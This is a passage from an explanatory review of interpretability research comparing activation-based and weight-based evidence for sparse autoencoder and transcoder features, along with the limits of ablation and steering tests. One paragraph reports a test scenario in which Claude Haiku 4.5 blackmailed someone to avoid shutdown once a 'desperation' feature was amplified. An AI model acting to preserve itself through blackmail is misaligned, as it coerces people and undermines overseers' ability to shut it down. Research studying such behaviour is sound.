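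They used an algorithm to match the features of the two SAEs one-to-one, so that the matched vectors were as similar as possible on average. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors had the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). By this definition, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each for a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

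Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one matched no feature in the other eight.

Many of these unmatched features still look meaningful. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 in a detection test. Its closest match in the second SAE fires on fragments of longer words, often in languages other than English. Features that recur in more SAEs have better descriptions on average, but a feature with a good description may not recur.

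ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty have more features in common than TopK SAEs do. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared. Larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their features, and longer training increases the overlap.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that feature stability depends heavily on k, the number of features active at once. They trained three TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M at each of three values of k. After a billion tokens of training, the share of features in one SAE that had a match in both others was about 64% when k was 64, 56% when it was 128, and 3% when it was 256. Most features hardly ever fired when k was 256, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable. These figures are not directly comparable with those of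 Paulo and Belrose, because this study compared only decoder vectors and allowed several features to share a match.

The features that did recur seem to have the same triggers. Lim, Dasari and colleagues compared the activations of matched features on the same text and found a median correlation of 0.90 when k was 64 or 128. The median for the second-best match was no more than 0.03. They could also predict fairly well which features would recur using six measurements from a single SAE. The best predictor was how close a feature's decoder vector was to its nearest neighbours, and features in crowded regions were more likely to recur. This surprised them because they had expected each training run to divide up a crowded region differently.

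Low overlap between SAEs weakens any claim that an SAE lists the units the language model uses. It also weakens conclusions from a missing feature, because a researcher who finds no "deception" feature in one SAE might have found one by training another with a different seed. Low overlap does not show that the model changes how it works, since every SAE in a comparison describes the same activations of the same model. A statement about what activates a feature can still be true if the feature appears in only one SAE.

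### Dictionaries on unfamiliar text

A dictionary also depends on its training text, because activations on other text may vary mostly along directions other than those it learned. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, call the distance between the two sets of directions the faithfulness gap. They prove that a larger gap allows a larger loss from approximating the new activations with the dictionary's main directions.

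If a dictionary covers only the direction (1, 0), and activations on new text all lie along a line at 30 degrees to it, the dictionary misses sin² 30°, or 25%, of the activations' squared length. At 60 degrees, it would miss 75%.

Lim, Kim and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a small artificial network, where reconstruction error rose steadily as they moved inputs away from the training distribution. They then tested a repair on GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B, using web text from after the models' training, financial filings, and prompts designed to make models hallucinate. The repair rotates the decoder vectors towards the directions that matter on the new text and then adjusts them to fit about 2,000 recorded activations. It doesn't change the encoder, so each feature fires on the same inputs as before.

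On the hallucination prompts, replacing activations in GPT-2 with the original transcoder's output changed the model's loss by 0.0473, compared with 0.0014 for the repaired transcoder. The repair therefore helped on this unfamiliar text, but the figures don't measure how much accuracy the original transcoder had lost in the move from familiar text. Refitting the decoder might have improved results on the familiar text too.

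A smaller faithfulness gap also doesn't always mean a better explanation. When Lim, Kim and colleagues applied only the rotation, the gap closed completely, but a score for how much the model's prediction depends on the most important features fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The score rose to 0.96 only after they refitted the decoder, which reopened the gap slightly.

In one example, they took three transcoder features on a prompt that GPT-2 should complete with "American" and calculated how much each one directly promoted words for nationalities compared with unrelated words. With the original decoder, the total was −0.55, which suggests that the features worked against nationalities. With the repaired decoder, it was +1.39. The language model, the prompt and the features' activations were identical in both calculations, yet a researcher who used the decoder vectors as wiring evidence for the features'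 combined effect would have reached opposite conclusions from the two decoders. The example covers only one prompt and three features, so it does not show how often such reversals happen.

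## Which evidence better predicts the result of an intervention

When activation evidence and wiring evidence suggest different roles for a feature, a researcher can change the feature and observe the effect. If the feature promotes the word "green", ablating it should make "green" less likely, and steering it upwards should make "green" more likely. Both kinds of evidence lead to such predictions, so researchers use interventions to compare them.

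### What an intervention measures

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define a feature's effect for a particular pair of inputs and a particular outcome. For example, the inputs could be "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the outcome could be how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" as the next word:

preference = log P("are") − log P("is")

To measure a feature's effect, researchers run the model on "The teacher" but set the feature to its activation on "The teachers". The effect is the resulting change in the model's preference. If the preference rises from −3 to −1, the effect is 2. When they have only one input, they set the feature to zero instead.

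Marks and colleagues used estimates of these effects to find the SAE features behind subject-verb agreement. Ablating only a few of the features removed the model's ability to choose the right verb form. To get the same result with neurons, they had to ablate hundreds in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B. But they selected the features by estimated effect, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone could have identified them from activation records or connections.

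### Ranking features that look alike

Anthropic's notes of May 2026 compare features that are hard to tell apart, such as the two green features, by looking at the later features each one connects to. These connections are ranked by TWERA, which is the virtual weight adjusted for how often and how strongly two features are active together. The green feature that matters for the answer about grass connects to features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that makes the model output "green". The other connects to features that predict the next digits of a hex colour code or recognise code that sets a colour.

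Because of these connections, the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, and suppressing the hex feature changed the answer. This is good evidence for the connections because the researchers made the prediction before the test, and the activation records had not suggested trying that question. A fuller test would also suppress the colour-naming feature on the hex question, to check that the two features do different things.

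To test whether this works more generally, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group had similar activating examples and promoted similar tokens, but only one of them changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. For "What is the color of a sapphire?", one group contained a feature for naming blue, a feature for red, green and blue as a set, and a more general colour feature. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "blue" to "red", while suppressing the others did not change it.

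The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. They varied what it knew about the features, and repeated each ranking with the features in different orders. The score is the normalised rank of the correct feature:

normalised rank = (predicted rank − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A score of 0 means that the model always put the correct feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. The results were:

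| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.457 |
| Activating examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating examples and later features | 0.381 |
| Activating examples, promoted tokens and later features | 0.355 |

With activating examples alone, the model did little better than chance. Adding the later features helped more than adding the promoted tokens, but the improvement was modest. In a group of four, a score of 0.457 means the correct feature's average position was 2.37, and 0.355 means it was 2.07.

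Ten groups is also a very small sample. Moving the correct feature from last place to first in only one group would improve the average by 0.1, about the whole difference between the first and last rows. Anthropic gives no error bars and presents the work as preliminary.

The selection of features also gave any new information an advantage. The researchers chose groups with similar activating examples and similar promoted tokens, so neither kind of evidence could help much. The experiment therefore shows that connections can help when the usual evidence fails, but not how often it fails.

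It also doesn't compare activation evidence with wiring evidence alone, because every condition gave the model activating examples and TWERA itself includes activation data. Ranking the later features only by how often they are active together with the feature would show how much the weights contribute.

The researchers also applied the method to several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5, in a test scenario where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one feature's connections suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and that feature was the only one that made the model blackmail someone when the researchers strengthened it.

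### Descriptions based on inputs and outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with thousands of features from several language models. They wrote descriptions from three sources of information:

- **Activating examples:** the texts on which the feature fires most strongly.
- **Promoted tokens:** the tokens that the feature's output vector most raises or lowers according to the logit lens. This uses only the weights.
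- **Amplification:** the tokens whose logits change most when the feature is held at a high value on 32 random pieces of text.

They tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation than the second five. In the output test, they amplified the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judging model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

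The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test. The margins of error are one to three percentage points.

| Source of the description | Gemma-2 residual-stream SAEs | Gemma-2 MLP SAEs | Llama-3.1 residual-stream SAEs | Llama-3.1 Instruct neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
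| Promoted tokens | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Amplification | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, combined as raw data | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three descriptions joined together | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

Activating examples were the best single source for the input test in every column. Results on the output test were more mixed than Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest when they write that the output-centred methods did better on it for all models. Promoted tokens clearly beat activating examples in two columns, made no clear difference for Gemma's MLP features, and did worse for Llama's SAE features.

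Descriptions based on amplifying the feature did better on the output test than those based on activating examples in three columns, and about equally well in the fourth. But amplification has a built-in advantage, because the test also amplifies the feature. The descriptions are based on how amplification changed one set of texts, and the test measures whether it changes another set in a similar way. Promoted tokens are therefore the fairer test of whether a feature's weights predict its effects.

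Combining the sources usually helped. For Gemma's residual-stream features, adding promoted tokens to the activating examples raised the input score from 56.6 to 66.9 but the output score only from 49.2 to 52.0. The promoted tokens seem to have helped the explainer model describe what activates a feature. Promoted tokens and amplification together, without activating examples, reached 63.0 on the output test, close to the 64.9 for all three. For Llama's neurons, no combination beat promoted tokens alone on the output test.

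The difference from Anthropic's results, where promoted tokens hardly helped, is probably due to the choice of alternatives. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared each feature with two random ones. A list of promoted tokens is often enough to distinguish a feature for games from a feature for chemistry, but it can't distinguish two features that both promote "green".

Good descriptions of what activates a feature may not tend to be good descriptions of its effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Paulo and colleagues that found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and a score based on interventions.

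Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the descriptions for 100 Gemma features that had passed both tests. The descriptions based on activating examples and on promoted tokens were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they covered different but complementary aspects, and for another 23%, the promoted tokens suggested a broader concept. For the remaining 13%, the two descriptions had no clear relation. A companion post, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gives an example of complementary descriptions. One feature fires on events such as "Inauguration" and "Election" and promotes words such as "day" and "year", which suggests phrases like "election year".

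Information about outputs can also help find triggers missing from activation records. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features that Neuronpedia listed as dead, meaning that no text in its dataset had activated them. They wrote 1,600 prompts for each feature, using its output-centred descriptions and the tokens those descriptions were based on. Among the residual-stream features, 62% activated on at least one prompt, compared with 9.1% of the MLP features.

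Most of the successful prompts consisted of only a start-of-text marker and one token. A single activation shows that a feature shouldn't be called dead just because it didn't activate on one dataset. But with so many attempts per feature, it doesn't show that the description was accurate or that the feature has a role in ordinary text.

### Guessing a trigger without reading the text

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much a researcher can learn about a feature's trigger from connections alone. They randomly chose nine transcoder features in the ninth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers and tried to work out what activated each one without reading any of the activating text. They could use any information from the weights. They could identify a prompt only by its number in the dataset, but they could calculate which features were active on it and how much each contributed. They read the activating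 examples only after settling on a guess.

This procedure guards against confirmation bias. Someone who has already read a feature's activating examples may overlook connections that don't fit them, even when those connections reveal another trigger or a fault in the method.

For one feature, they started with token 37 of prompt 5,701, where it was strongly active. Tracing its connections gave these clues:

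- Two first-layer features for semicolons contributed from token 37 itself.
- A feature for years contributed from token 36.
- A feature for surnames contributed from token 35.
- A feature for opening brackets contributed from token 31.

They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in academic citations. A second prompt supported this guess because it involved a feature for words such as "Accessed" and "Springer". The activating examples confirmed it, and the first prompt turned out to be "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

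Many of the activating examples had a comma before the year, which was not apparent from the connections. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore tried a citation with and without the comma. The feature's activation was 12.5 with it and 12.1 without it, so the description based on the connections was correct without the comma. A reader of the activating examples might have included it.

The guesses for all nine features were:

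| Guess from the connections | What the activating text showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
| The word "All" | The same | Success |
| "Told" or "said" in an interview | The same | Success |
| "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | The same | Success |
| Mostly uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
| Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Only forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
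| Not offering or providing something, perhaps in legal text | The same, in any kind of text | Mostly a success |
| Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A wider range of local contexts | Failure |
| "Biology" as a subject of study | Several subjects, including chemistry and economics | Failure |

Seven of the nine studies also banned information about which first-layer features were active on a prompt. These features often respond to a single token, so a list of the active ones can reveal much of the text. Most of the guesses in these seven studies were still right or nearly right.

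Nine features are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the researchers judged their own guesses. One success was predicting that a feature would be mostly uninterpretable. The method also used activation data to choose the prompts, all of which activated the feature strongly. This may explain why the guess for "with a total estimated" failed. The guess fitted many of the strongest examples, but the weaker ones were quite different.

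The connections between transcoder features could not fully explain what triggers the "caught" feature, because the transcoders distinguish two uses of the word much less sharply than GPT-2 does. In GPT-2, the feature's activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLP blocks, the activations were 16.5 and 9.0.

These studies tested guesses about what triggers a feature, mostly by comparing the guesses with text that activates it. They show that connections can provide much of the information a researcher would normally get by reading examples, but they don't test whether connections predict a feature's effects.

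### When weights and causal tests disagree

Another set of case studies compared weight-based readings of SAE features in one- and two-layer transformers with interventions on the features' inputs. An MLP block lay between the tokens and each feature, so the researchers approximated the block by its gradient, which describes how the block responds to small changes around one particular input. They then calculated which tokens should activate the feature.

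One feature seemed to fire only on an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, as in a list of strings in computer code. The weights also pointed to a Hindi character, a link that was not evident from the top activating examples. When the model was run on that character, it too pushed the feature towards firing, though less strongly.

For another feature, which fires on the ending of words such as "doesn't", the weights misleadingly suggested that attention hardly mattered. On one example, the attention heads contributed only 0.34 from tokens other than the start-of-text marker. But when the researchers replaced the attention output with its value from a prompt on which the feature did not fire, the feature's activation changed by 1.12. The intervention included non-linear effects in the MLP block that the gradient does not capture.

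The weights also pointed to some unexpected tokens, and only some of these affected the feature's activation. For a feature that fires on "it is", the weights pointed to the fragment "undes", and the activation was 1.63 on "undes it is", compared with 1.39 on "then it is". For the feature that fires on an opening bracket and quotation mark, the weights through one attention head pointed most strongly to "Illustration", which had no apparent effect in the first tests.

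The approximation worked best on inputs where a feature was already strongly active. In the two-layer model, the gradients for one feature's 24 strongest examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.70, so the feature depended on the input in nearly the same way across those examples. The average was 0.31 among the 24 weakest examples and 0.11 between the two groups. A weight-based reading that relies on one of these gradients may therefore not apply to the rest of the feature's range, a weakness it shares with top-activating examples.

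Transcoders avoid the gradient, but their weights do not always fully explain the result of an intervention. Dunefsky and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which it should complete with a later year. They replaced one MLP block with a transcoder, kept only the features whose activations varied most across 100 such prompts, and set the rest to zero. They then measured how much more probability the model assigned to later years than to earlier ones.

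Fewer than 24 transcoder features did better than the same number of neurons, but performance fell sharply when the 24th feature was added. The three features that varied most promote years after the one in the prompt, as the task requires, while the 24th promotes all years about equally. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that this might explain the fall. However, their score only compares the years with each other, so raising all of them by exactly the same amount would not change it. The weights helped identify an odd feature, but its similar effect on all years can't fully explain the fall.

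### What an intervention can miss

Interventions are a better test of a feature's effect than either kind of evidence alone, but each result applies only to the prompts the researcher chose, as the hex feature shows. An intervention that doesn't change the output is especially weak evidence, because the feature may matter on other prompts, or other parts of the model may compensate for its removal.

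The result also depends on what the researcher measures. One feature may change the preference between "are" and "is" but not which noun comes next, while another may change the style of the answer but not the verb.

The experimenter also chooses the value that replaces the feature's activation. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on the current prompt and an average of 4. Setting it to zero removes 5 units of its output, while setting it to its average removes only 1. If the feature is nearly always active, the rest of the model may almost never receive a zero from it, and the model's output could change because that value is unusual. But if the feature is active on nearly every prompt in the test set, replacing its activation with the average could hide an important effect.

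Steering can push a feature's activation outside its normal range. Suppose that a feature's activation never exceeds 10 and that it has an interference weight of 0.05 to an unrelated feature, which needs an input of 2 to fire. In normal use, the first feature contributes at most 0.5, which is too little to make the unrelated feature fire on its own. If a researcher raises the activation to 100, the contribution becomes 5 and the unrelated feature fires. The text may then change in a way the first feature never causes on its own in normal use.

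Gur-Arieh and colleagues say it is difficult to choose an intervention strength that is effective but not destructive. They adjusted the strength until the model's next-token predictions differed from the original ones by a fixed amount. This makes the tests of different features more comparable, but it doesn't guarantee that activations stay within their normal range, because a feature with a weak effect may need an extreme activation to change the predictions that much. The researchers also acknowledge that their output test is fairly noisy.

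Anthropic's ranking test has a similar problem. It used negative multiplicative steering, which multiplies the feature's activation by a negative number. A transcoder feature's activation is never negative in ordinary use, so this removes the feature's usual output and also writes its opposite. When the answer about grass changed from "Green" to "Red", the cause may have been the missing support for green, the added push against it, or both. Setting the activation to zero would help separate these explanations.

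Replacing a feature's activation with its value on another real input, as Marks and colleagues do with pairs of sentences, keeps the feature within its normal range but can still create an unusual combination of activations. For example, if a researcher gives the model a sentence about one teacher but sets one feature to its value on a sentence about several teachers, other features may still represent the subject as singular.

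Testing every feature on many prompts also takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate the effects. Marks and colleagues use gradients to estimate the effects of many features at once. They found that the fastest version was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the earliest parts of the model, so they used a slower version that averages the gradient over ten steps between the two activations. Researchers may therefore need to test a feature directly before dismissing it because its estimated effect is small.

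An intervention on an SAE or transcoder feature depends partly on the dictionary that defines the feature, because researchers remove a feature by subtracting its decoder vector from the model's activations. In the nationality example, removing the three features could therefore raise the logits of nationality words with the original decoder but lower them with the refitted one.
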